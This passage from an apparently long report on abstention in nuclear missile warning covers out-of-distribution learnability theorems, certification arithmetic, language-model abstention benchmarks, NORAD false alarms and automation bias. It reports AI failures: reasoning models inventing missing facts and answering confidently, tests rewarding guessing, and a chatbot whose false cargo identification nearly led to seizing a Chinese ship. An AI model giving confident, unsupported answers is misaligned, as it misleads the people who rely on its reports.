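With a probability of at least 1 − δ, Rejectron abstains on at most ε of the inputs from *P* and gives a wrong label to at most 2ε of the inputs from *Q*. ε grows with *d*, the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the rules are by the largest number of points they can label in every possible combination. A weighted sum of nine features with a threshold has a *d* of 10. With 100,000 labelled tracks, 100,000 unlabelled ones and a δ of 5%, ε is about 10%, so the limit on wrong labels is about 20%. Collecting the unlabelled tracks would take 15 months at 6,500 events a month. If *d* is above about 1,000, as it is for most neural networks, ε exceeds 100% and there is no guarantee. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better in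 general, because for some kinds of rule the error cannot shrink faster than √(*d*/*n*).

A limit of 20% doesn't guarantee that the classifier will catch a missile that appears only once. One event is 0.015% of a month's traffic of 6,500, so the theorem would hold even if the classifier confidently dismissed the only new missile of the month. The limit on wrong labels is also a share of all new inputs, including those on which the classifier abstains. If it abstained on 95% of the new inputs and mislabelled the rest, its error by this measure would be only 5%, even though every label it gave was wrong.

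The method's abstention rate on new inputs has no fixed limit. It is at most the rate on old inputs plus the total variation distance between *P* and *Q*, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the two distributions. If the distributions do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the classifier may abstain on every new input.

PQ learning also assumes that inputs with the same features always have the same correct label. A missile designed to look exactly like a gas flare would violate this assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that if labels are noisy and the best rule errs on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee errors and abstentions below the order of √η, so 1% noise can lead to errors and abstentions of something like 10%.

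Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, extend the approach to sequences of decisions, such as driving a car. Their system imitates an expert and stops as soon as one of a small set of rival policies, all consistent with the expert's recorded actions, would act differently. It needs recordings of situations the same expert encountered in the new environment, though not of the expert's actions there. No such recordings can exist for a warning system facing its first nuclear attack. A warning crew also cannot reach safety by ceasing to assess an attack, as a car can by stopping at the roadside.

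| Method | What it limits | Main assumption | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv's threshold | Error rate among the answers | New inputs follow the same distribution as the labelled examples | Labelled examples beforehand, then only the input |
| Conformal prediction | Share of label sets without the correct label | New inputs and labelled examples are exchangeable | Labelled examples beforehand, then only the input |
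| PQ learning | Wrong answers as a share of new inputs, and abstentions on old ones | The correct label depends only on the features, through a fairly simple rule | Labelled old examples, plus many unlabelled new ones before it answers |

PQ learning might therefore suit a nightly review better than a live warning. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a similar use in medicine, where recognising a cluster of odd lung scans as a new disease would be valuable even in hindsight. A warning center could look for clusters of events unlike those in its archive and ask analysts to label them.

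### When no detector can succeed

An OOD detector normally has no examples from *Q*. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether an algorithm that sees only familiar examples can still learn to flag unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest error that any available rule could achieve. This must happen at one common rate for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

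If every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions is permitted, detection is not learnable, except in trivial cases where there is no choice between rules. This is mainly because the distributions can overlap. Suppose unfamiliar inputs have exactly the same features as familiar ones. The best rule flags nothing if 10% of inputs are unfamiliar and everything if 90% are, and it errs on 10% of inputs in both cases. The familiar examples are the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't tell which rule to choose, and the wrong one errs on 90% of inputs.

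Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable even when overlap is forbidden, for many sets of rules with a finite VC dimension. For standard neural networks, they found that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital sensors meet this condition because their readings have limited precision, but this is of little practical use, since ten measurements with 1,000 possible values each allow 10³⁰ different inputs.

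Detectors often produce a ranking instead of a yes or no. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, proves similar impossibility results for the area under the curve, which researchers use to judge rankings. Both papers also contain positive results, including for images whose content and style differ clearly from those of the training images. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

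Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found the original definition too strict because it requires a single number of examples, fixed in advance, to be enough for every permitted pair. They also considered a weaker standard, in which the algorithm detects when it has enough examples but nobody can say beforehand how many it will need.

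Even this weaker success is impossible if the only restriction is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. However many examples an algorithm has seen, a new input could be either unfamiliar or familiar but rare. Garov and Chaudhuri showed that if a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, every algorithm has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) in some cases. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this minimum is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error from flagging nothing. Their proof also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would be enough when some available rule separates the inputs perfectly.

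Further restrictions make detection possible.

| What developers know about the inputs | Can an algorithm eventually succeed? | Can they fix the number of examples in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Only if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited, known size |
| They don't overlap, and the density of either group changes no faster than a known rate | Yes | Only if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited, known size |
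| They don't overlap, and the familiar inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | Not with two or more features | No |
| The same, and the familiar inputs have a probability density, so they can't pile up on the region's edge | Yes | No, even if the size is known |

In the gap case, for example, every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The algorithm can then draw a ball of radius τ around each training example and flag everything outside the balls. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it flags fewer familiar ones as it gets more training examples.

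The number of examples needed can be enormous, however. If a ball covers about a tenth of the range of each feature, filling a space of ten features takes roughly ten billion balls. Real tracks probably occupy only a small part of that space, which may explain why detectors do better in practice than the theorems suggest. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that common benchmarks have convenient properties that the worst cases lack.

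The difficult part for a warning system is knowing τ, because the theorem requires developers to state in advance how different every unfamiliar input will be. Physics might justify such a statement for meteors, whose speed sets them apart. But the enemy's engineers determine how different a new missile will be, and they may have good reason to keep the difference small.

### What happened to one certificate after a shift

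*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) examines how often finite data can produce a guarantee at all and what happens to that guarantee when the inputs change. The guarantee covers precision, the share of a classifier's answers that are right, which equals one minus selective risk.

Suppose a classifier gets 5% of its answers wrong, and its developers want to certify with 95% confidence that its precision is at least 90%. To have an 80% chance of succeeding, they need 179 examples that the classifier answers. Certifying 50 groups separately, such as 50 types of missile, takes 450 such examples for each group. If the classifier gets 9% of its answers wrong, close to the permitted 10%, the number rises to 13,407 for each group.

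Priye and colleagues then tested how well certificates hold when the data shift, using requests to a digital assistant. Out-of-scope requests, which match none of the assistant's functions, made up 6.25% of the original pool. When the researchers raised that share to 30% and left the threshold unchanged, precision fell to 0.753, below the study's usual target of 0.90. About 25 of every 100 answers the classifier gave were wrong, while the target allows at most ten.

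Recalibration could repair this but would reduce coverage. Reweighting the calibration data with the exact new proportions raised precision to 0.935, but coverage was only 0.455, so the classifier declined more than half of the requests. With estimated proportions, precision was 0.867 and coverage 0.687. At best, a warning center could estimate the proportions, because it would not know how many of today's tracks are unfamiliar.

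Reweighting does nothing if the inputs look the same but their correct labels change, as they would if missiles began to imitate flares. The researchers simulated this by turning some confident, correct answers into errors. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating on freshly labelled data brought precision to 0.913 with coverage of 0.517. At 10%, no recalibrated classifier obtained a certificate, so all of them abstained on every input. Automatic monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

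Requests to an assistant are very different from infrared tracks, so the exact figures don't transfer, but the experiment shows how large the effect of a changed mixture can be. Recalibrating after a change of label also requires correct labels from the new conditions, and for an attack with a new missile, those labels would arrive after the decision.

### What a clean test record proves

Even without any shift, a perfect test result proves less than it seems to. Suppose a filter misses real missiles at a rate *p* and developers test it on *n* independent examples. The chance that it misses none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

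(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, if no failures occur in *n* independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv's equation gives the same bound when there are no errors and δ is 5%. To show that its miss rate is below 1% at this confidence level, a system would have to be tested on about 300 real missiles and miss none of them.

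According to Sodders (2023), the False Track Reduction filter discarded no real event in a study of more than 100,000 tracks. The number of real tracks in the study is unpublished. If it had the field's ratio of about 1,200 false tracks to each real one, which Reim also reports, it contained about 83 real tracks (100,000 / 1,201). By the rule of three, the result would then be compatible with a miss rate as high as 3/83, or 3.6%, which is about one real missile in 28. At the field's rate of about 65 real events a year, a filter with that miss rate would discard two or three of them annually.

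The actual mix could be very different. Developers often use more balanced data, and if half of the 100,000 tracks were real, the same result would put the miss rate below 0.006%, or about 1 in 17,000. Publishing the number of real tracks would settle which estimate is closer to the truth.

Both calculations also assume that the trials are independent. If 40 of 83 real tracks came from one barrage of identical missiles, the test would provide much less information than 83 independent tracks would, because a filter that recognised one of the 40 would probably recognise them all. The result applies only to missiles like those in the archive.

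Setting a separate limit for each missile type requires more testing. To show with 95% confidence overall that the miss rate is below 1% for each of 50 types, developers would need about 690 tests per type without a miss, or 34,400 in total. Collecting that many real events would take more than 500 years.

### One error a century

A nuclear warning system arguably needs a failure rate much lower than 1%. If the target is one serious error a century, a system that examines 6,500 events a month, or 78,000 a year, can make only one such error in 7.8 million events. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes about 23 million events (3 × 7.8 million) without an error, or 300 years of traffic.

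Demonstrating a limit of one error in *T* years takes about 3*T* years of error-free operation, however many events the system examines each year. Showing that it misses at most one missile a century would therefore take about 300 years without a miss, even though only about 19,500 events in that time would be real. If one miss occurred during the test, the required time would rise to about 474 years. An archive covering ten error-free years could show only that errors happen less than about once every three years.

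The target makes sense only for errors that get through the whole chain. A filter that still passes more than a thousand false tracks a month would miss it on the first day if each one counted, even though an operator can easily dismiss them. But the record of the whole chain is short too. No false alarm is known to have caused a nuclear launch in the 66 years since the moonrise at Thule, and taken alone, that record excludes only rates above about one such launch in 22 years. It is also one-sided in the same way as the list of famous alarms. And the systems have changed so much since 1960 that the early years are weak evidence about the present.

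Butler and Finelli also argued in 1993 that testing can't establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, because the tests would take far too long. Aviation engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate on one machine would take about 340,000 years. One error a century is roughly one in 880,000 hours, which is about a thousand times less demanding. But an aircraft maker can shorten the test by running many copies of a program at once, while a warning center has to wait for real events.

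### Simulation and independent barriers

Simulation could supply the missing events, as well as mass attacks and missiles that nobody has fired. A computer that processes 1,000 simulated tracks a second would get through 23 million in six and a half hours.

Testing on simulated tracks would give a limit on the error rate for simulated tracks. The error rate in operation can be higher by as much as the total variation distance between simulated and real events. To certify one error in 7.8 million this way, developers would have to show that this distance is less than one in 7.8 million, which would require at least as much real data as the original test. In practice, the main danger is an event that the simulator's designers never thought of. For example, engineers who forgot the moon when they designed a radar would also have left it out of a simulation.

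Simulation is still very good at finding errors, because a single simulated missile that the filter discards exposes a fault. In a few cases it can also prove that there are no errors. For example, a program that checks whether the number of missiles reported has fallen since the last warning message has a small, known set of possible inputs, so engineers can test or prove its behaviour for all of them.

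A more promising reply is that no single component has to be so reliable. Suppose a false report must pass a filter, a radar check and a conference of commanders before it can do harm, and each wrongly passes 1 in 200. If their errors are independent, all three fail together once in 8 million events, which meets the target. Showing that a component meets the 1 in 200 rate takes only about 600 trials without an error. The filter would process 600 events in three days. American command posts held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980, and at that pace 600 conferences would take about six years.

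The calculation holds only if the barriers fail independently. If a shared fault defeated all three once in 100,000 events, the system would fail about every 15 months, however well each barrier had done in its own test. The 600 trials would probably not reveal such a fault, and ruling it out by experiment would again take 23 million events. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with redundant software.

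Barriers are still worth having, but the test results could not confirm the figure of one in 8 million. That figure would rest on the engineers' judgement that they had found all the important shared causes of error.

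## Abstention by language models used in intelligence warning

The classifiers discussed so far belong to tactical warning, which detects missile launches from sensor data. Strategic warning is a judgement, days or months ahead, that an attack may be coming. It relies on agents' reports, intercepted messages, photographs and news, and analysts have far more of these than they can read. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can summarise this material and answer questions about it.

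Companies already sell such tools for warning. Fortune (2024) reports that a contractor, Rhombus Power, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty. The company also says it alerts government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. The Ukraine forecast was right, but one success can't show whether the 80% figure was calibrated, meaning that about four in five forecasts made with that certainty come true, and invasions are too rare to provide many more tests.

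Strategic warning also changes the prior probability of an attack, and so how much evidence commanders need before they believe a sensor report. A false summary that convinced them an attack was close would make them much more likely to believe a later false alarm, while a falsely reassuring summary could lead them to dismiss a real attack more easily.

### Unanswerable questions that look ordinary

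Developers of a track classifier can at least compare a new track with an archive of old ones. The training text of a commercial language model can run to trillions of words, and the company usually keeps most of the details secret, so an analyst can't check whether the text covers a given subject. Almost any question in plain English will also resemble something in that text.

A question can be unanswerable without looking unusual. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much medicine to give a dog, at 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. An analyst might similarly ask how many missiles at a base are ready to fire when the available reports count only the launchers. The wording would not trigger an out-of-distribution detector. Conversely, a question about a code name invented last week is unfamiliar but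 easy to answer if the attached report explains the name.

Kirichenko and colleagues group the questions a model should decline into six kinds, which overlap and don't cover every case. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of question | Why a definite answer would be wrong | Example from strategic warning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | No agreed answer exists | Will the country attack next spring? |
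| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Why did it recall its ambassador? (It did not.) |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who commands its rocket forces? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on a point of view | Is its leader reasonable? |
| Underspecified context | The documents lack a necessary detail | How many missiles are ready? (The report counts launchers.) |
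| Underspecified intent | The question itself is unclear | Has the brigade moved? (There are four brigades.) |

Abstention has a looser meaning for a language model than for a classifier, which either gives a label or doesn't. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that avoids a direct answer, including "I don't know", a statement that the evidence is uncertain, and a partial answer that points out what is missing. They exclude refusals made for safety or policy reasons. This exclusion matters for nuclear subjects because a model that declines to discuss warheads may be following a company rule, in which case the analyst would learn nothing about the evidence from its refusal.

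### How a language model can express doubt

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. The model produces its reply, such as "90%", in the same way as the rest of its answer. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which such statements were a poor guide to accuracy or worked badly on new kinds of question. They also cite work in which further training improved the statements, or a suitable prompt produced probabilities that were better calibrated in larger models.

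Another method is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a poorly supported answer may change from one attempt to the next. Comparing the exact wording would exaggerate the disagreement, since "the 5th Brigade moved" and "it was the 5th Brigade" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping answers that imply each other. If *P*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*, the semantic entropy in bits is

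H = −Σ_c *P*(*c*) log₂ *P*(*c*).

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, each time in different words. Seven answers name the 5th Brigade, two name the 12th, and one says that no brigade moved. The semantic entropy is 1.16 bits, whereas counting every wording separately would give 3.32 bits. If all ten answers named the 5th Brigade, the semantic entropy would be zero.

A semantic entropy of zero shows only that the model's answers are consistent. If the model has learned a false fact, or misreads a document the same way each time, all ten answers will be wrong, just as every member of an ensemble can make the same mistake. Asking another company's model may not help much, since Kim and colleagues found that different companies' models often choose the same wrong answer.

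Developers can also train a model to decline by showing it unanswerable questions paired with suitable replies. The model then needs no extra computation when an analyst uses it, but it may learn to decline only the kinds of questions it was shown.

### What AbstentionBench measured

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to test how well models decline to answer questions without special help. They reviewed 82 collections of questions, kept 17 and made three more by removing necessary information from mathematics and science problems. The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions, including answerable ones so that a model can't succeed by declining everything. They tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and several with public weights.

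The main measure is recall, the share of questions where the model should abstain on which it did. Another language model classified each response as an abstention or not. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 88% of a sample, so small differences in recall between models are not very meaningful.

Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. GPT-4o and a much smaller public model, Qwen 2.5 32B, had the best averages, but no model was best on every set. Size made almost no difference among Meta's Llama models, which ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models rarely abstained when they should have answered, so their main fault was answering too often.

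More accurate models were not reliably better at abstaining. On questions whose answers had changed since training, they abstained less. This is worrying for intelligence warning, where the important fact may be the latest change in a military's behaviour.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, were even worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention was 24% lower on average. The reasoning models did worse even on mathematics and science, which their training had emphasised. When a problem lacked necessary information, they often invented it and then solved the problem.

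Raising the reasoning limit of one of these models from 512 to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) made its answers to solvable problems more accurate, but it abstained on unsolvable ones only as often as before or less. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed, so this may not apply to all reasoning models.

The intermediate steps often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This failure may be easier to fix than a lack of information, because developers might be able to get the models to state their doubts in the final answer. An analyst could also read the intermediate steps, but treating every doubt in them as an abstention made the models appear to abstain on many questions they should have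 answered.

A prompt describing when to abstain led both ordinary and reasoning models to abstain more often when they should, with few additional needless abstentions. An intelligence agency could easily adopt such a prompt, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it enables models to reason about uncertainty.

The commercial models in this test are several generations old, so its scores don't measure the models an analyst might use in late 2026. Its comparisons between training methods may stay valid for longer, provided that developers still train models in similar ways.

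### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Developers who select models by these scores will favour those that guess.

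A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and a wrong one costs *k* points, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*.

"I don't know" still scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if this expression is positive. To make *t* the lowest confidence at which a model should answer, testers can set the penalty to

*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

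Substituting this into the expected score and multiplying by 1 − *t*, which is positive, leaves *p* − *t*. The model should therefore answer if *p* is above *t* and abstain if it is below. This is Chow's rule again, with a penalty of 1 − *t* for abstaining.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one model guesses and gets a quarter right, for a total of 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The other responds "I don't know" to all 40.

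| Confidence needed to answer, *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 90% | 9 | −200 | 60 |

On a leaderboard that doesn't penalize wrong answers, a model that guesses when unsure ranks above one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main tests that companies compete on, and to state the confidence threshold *t* in the instructions so that a model can adjust to it. They think adding separate tests for false answers would do little while the main tests still reward guessing.

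AbstentionBench provides some support for this argument. Kirichenko and colleagues tracked abstention in one family of public models, Tülu 3, through successive stages of training. It fell in the stage that rewarded correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. But on questions with missing context, it had already fallen sharply in an earlier stage, when the models learned by imitating example answers. The researchers suspect that the examples included too few such questions. If so, improving abstention would require adding more of them, as well as better scoring.

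Like Chow's rule, the penalty depends on an accurate estimate of *p* and, in this simple form, treats all wrong answers as equally harmful.

### The report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The episode shows how a language model's mistake can enter the kind of report that strategic warning depends on, although it did not involve missile warning.

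According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, which summarises CNN's reporting, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* adds that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable.

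Four anonymous sources told CNN that the military moved towards intercepting the ship, with armed personnel preparing to board it and aircraft already in the air. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped to produce it and that it was wrong about the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", though nobody can know how China would have responded.

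The public accounts don't explain what prompted the closer look. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* says nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through beforehand, or whether the analyst knew of the error. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, one of CNN's sources said that such errors were not isolated cases in the intelligence agencies, but gave no count from which to calculate a rate.

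The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, did not respond to CNN. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general full access to investigate. Their letter also cites reports that an AI targeting system used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

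An abstention feature might not have stopped the false report. The chatbot's exact answer is not public, and it may have included a warning that the analyst overlooked or that AI removed when it rewrote the findings. Comparing repeated answers might have shown that the identification was weak if the intercepts were ambiguous, but not if the chatbot misread the manifest the same way every time, because its semantic entropy would then have been close to zero. A model trained to decline when it lacks information might still have answered, because the manifest and intercepts would have looked like enough.

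A record of each claim's source might have helped more. If the report had included the original manifest entry and a note that a chatbot had identified the cargo, its first readers could have checked the identification against the entry. Officials apparently did this only when aircraft were in the air.

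## What people do when the machine declines to answer

An abstention helps only if the person who receives the case can judge it better than the classifier in the time left. Suppose a classifier abstains on 100 tracks and would have labelled 60 of them correctly. An operator who gets 70 right improves the result by ten. But if 15 of the operator's correct answers come too late, only 55 are useful, and letting the classifier answer would have been better.

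To do better than the classifier, the operator usually needs something the classifier lacked. This may be a feature of the raw track that the software discarded. It may also be an independent source, such as a radar feed that bypasses the same software, which helps most when the track itself is ambiguous. Practice also matters, because an operator who has seen only routine tracks has little basis for judging a strange one.

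The operator also needs to know why the system flagged a track. When the track is unfamiliar, some detectors can identify which feature is unusual. The new missile in the earlier example had a Mahalanobis score of 5, of which 4 points came from its long burn and 1 from its speed.

### NORAD's confidence reports

In 1980, when a warning appeared on the screens, NORAD told the other command posts how far to trust it. Documents from that year mention two judgements. "System confidence" seems to have been about whether the equipment was producing valid data, while NORAD's own confidence, or assessment, was about whether North America was under attack. The two judgements could differ because a real attack could be under way even if the data were corrupt.

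NORAD's assessment affected whether a warning reached the president. In the late 1970s, if NORAD gave a medium or high assessment during a threat assessment conference, the officers went straight to a missile attack conference, which included the president.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a set of declassified memoranda, covers two errors on consecutive days. On 5 March 1980, technicians in the western United States were testing a PAVE PAWS radar, a type that detects submarine-launched missiles, before it entered service. Two simulations ran without trouble. At 19:44 Greenwich time they started another, and the radar's computer misclassified a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. A minute later NORAD convened a missile display conference, the lowest of three conference levels, and stated how confident it was in the report.

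The next day, NORAD was running a test with SAC, an infrared warning satellite and the Pentagon's command center when a ground station in Australia sent test data as if they were real, because a switch was in the wrong position. In their memorandum, the Joint Chiefs blamed the operator in Australia, but William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, wrote that the station had received a wrong order from Buckley in Colorado. NORAD convened a conference within minutes and again gave its assessment. No military forces reacted on either day.

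People recognised both errors quickly because they knew facts that were not in the data. The radar was not in service, so no report from it could be valid. All participants in the satellite test had received 72 hours' notice and shared an open voice line during the test. Nobody had to decide whether the track looked like a missile. A classifier's abstention would be easier to handle if the message also listed tests in progress and equipment under repair.

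Confidence reports had less influence on the decision to alert bomber crews. Hart and Goldwater report that until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, explains that SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous, so that the aircraft could survive if the attack was real.

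On 3 June, when a faulty chip produced false missile counts, SAC alerted its crews in less than two minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a conference only after false missiles appeared on the Pentagon's own display, 12 minutes after the first ones at SAC. The request for a formal NORAD assessment came later. On 6 June the conference began within two minutes, and NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays. That report prevented further action, but SAC had already ordered the crews to start their engines again.

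On both days the officers could check the computer's output against a good independent source, the sensors' own indications, which their boards showed beside it. Brown wrote that the lack of any sensor indication made them suspect a false alarm from the beginning. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles. After 3 June, NORAD installed a program to recognise the same fault if it returned, but when it did three days later, the program failed to catch it in time.

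Passing a doubtful case upwards can also have unintended effects. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer upgraded the call to a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level automatically started preparations to launch the Pacific airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack. A classifier's abstentions could set off similar preparations if each one led to a conference.

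### The rule that tied the bombers to confidence

Later that month, the Joint Chiefs told the commands not to move forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) describes a conference call held on 13 June to make sure all the commands understood the new procedures. The details of the call are still secret.

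A NORAD talking paper from July, *3/6 June False Indications*, gives the rule for the bombers. SAC would "not posture", meaning it would not raise its forces' readiness, until it received NORAD's system confidence, apparently at medium or high. The paper also mentions direct data from satellites or PAVE PAWS, but it is unclear whether these were an alternative or a further requirement. Hart and Goldwater describe the change more loosely, saying that under most conditions SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors.

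Under the rule, a false alarm alone no longer started the bombers' engines, but a slow confidence report from NORAD could delay them in a real attack. Hart and Goldwater stressed that bombers have very few minutes to escape. A two-minute wait, as on 6 June, might be acceptable, but a wait of more than 12 minutes, as on 3 June, could be longer than the flight of a missile from a nearby submarine. The commands had also opened permanent voice circuits to identify false displays, which may have improved safety as much as the rule did.

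Of the responses to doubt in this history, starting engines comes closest to being safe, because SAC can reverse it. Hart and Goldwater called it prudent, but it still carries risk. According to the National Security Archive, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and respond in kind. An unnamed official could not rule out such a chain reaction and hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

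In 1981 GAO judged that new message formats and error checks should prevent false alerts like those of June 1980. But in its 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, GAO reported that false events had continued. It also found that NORAD's computers and those of other commands processed data differently. Two command posts could therefore disagree because of their software, which would make the disagreement harder to interpret.

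NORAD reported no confidence after officers had compared the display with the sensors, so the other commands could reasonably treat the report as the end of the alarm. But a classifier abstains before anyone has checked, so its abstention is not evidence that the track is false. Crews used to NORAD's reports could easily treat an abstention as the end of the alarm too.

### How people handle a deferred case

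The way a system presents an abstention can change how well people judge the case. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. A group of models scored each picture for the presence of animals and deferred to a person when their combined score fell in a doubtful range. The researchers chose 80 deferred pictures so that the models' best guess was right for exactly half, then asked 198 people recruited online whether each picture showed an animal.

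Each participant saw 20 pictures in each of four conditions: with a message that the AI had deferred, with the AI's prediction, with both or with neither. People were right 58.4% of the time with neither and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. The published averages imply about 59% with both and about 56% with the prediction alone. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew a picture was difficult, but did not test this explanation.

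On pictures where the prediction was wrong, people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, against an average of 50.6% under the other messages and 50% by chance. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People also followed the AI more often when they were unsure of their own answer, as they probably will be in most deferred cases.

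The people and the models tended to fail on the same pictures. Without seeing the prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the pictures that the models classified correctly and on 50.5% of those the models got wrong. People can therefore share a network's errors, as another network can. A faint animal on the horizon is hard for both people and models to see, and the same could be true of a faint infrared track.

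The result also shows that people's accuracy on ordinary cases can be a misleading guide to their accuracy on deferred ones. Individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of pictures in the data used to design the system, but the participants did far worse on the deferred pictures. The comparison is not exact, because the volunteers and participants were different people and the researchers had balanced the pictures. A warning center should still measure its operators on the kinds of tracks that its classifier declines.

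Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same pattern in every dataset or at every level of expertise. Two specialists who took the test also did better when they knew the AI had deferred, though the other effects differed somewhat. For a warning center, the finding supports a cautious, easily tested design in which the screen shows the raw track and the abstention, and reveals the classifier's best guess only after the operator has recorded a judgement.

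### Trust in machine advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, used a military task to study automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. In a 2022 experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. They had seven or ten seconds to examine the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively tested or still being tested.

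The researchers found that reliance on the AI varied with experience in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

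In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, the public switched to a wrong answer on that advice 9.0% of the time, and the cadets 3.9%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

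The paper also reports that people rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, with almost no difference between the groups. It treats this as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to accept a machine's advice. The figure may be too high. Each of the 702 people had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used AI advice, so there should be about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice. The paper reports 1,592, which suggests that it also counts rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. People who kept their answer in those rounds would be counted as rejecting the advice.

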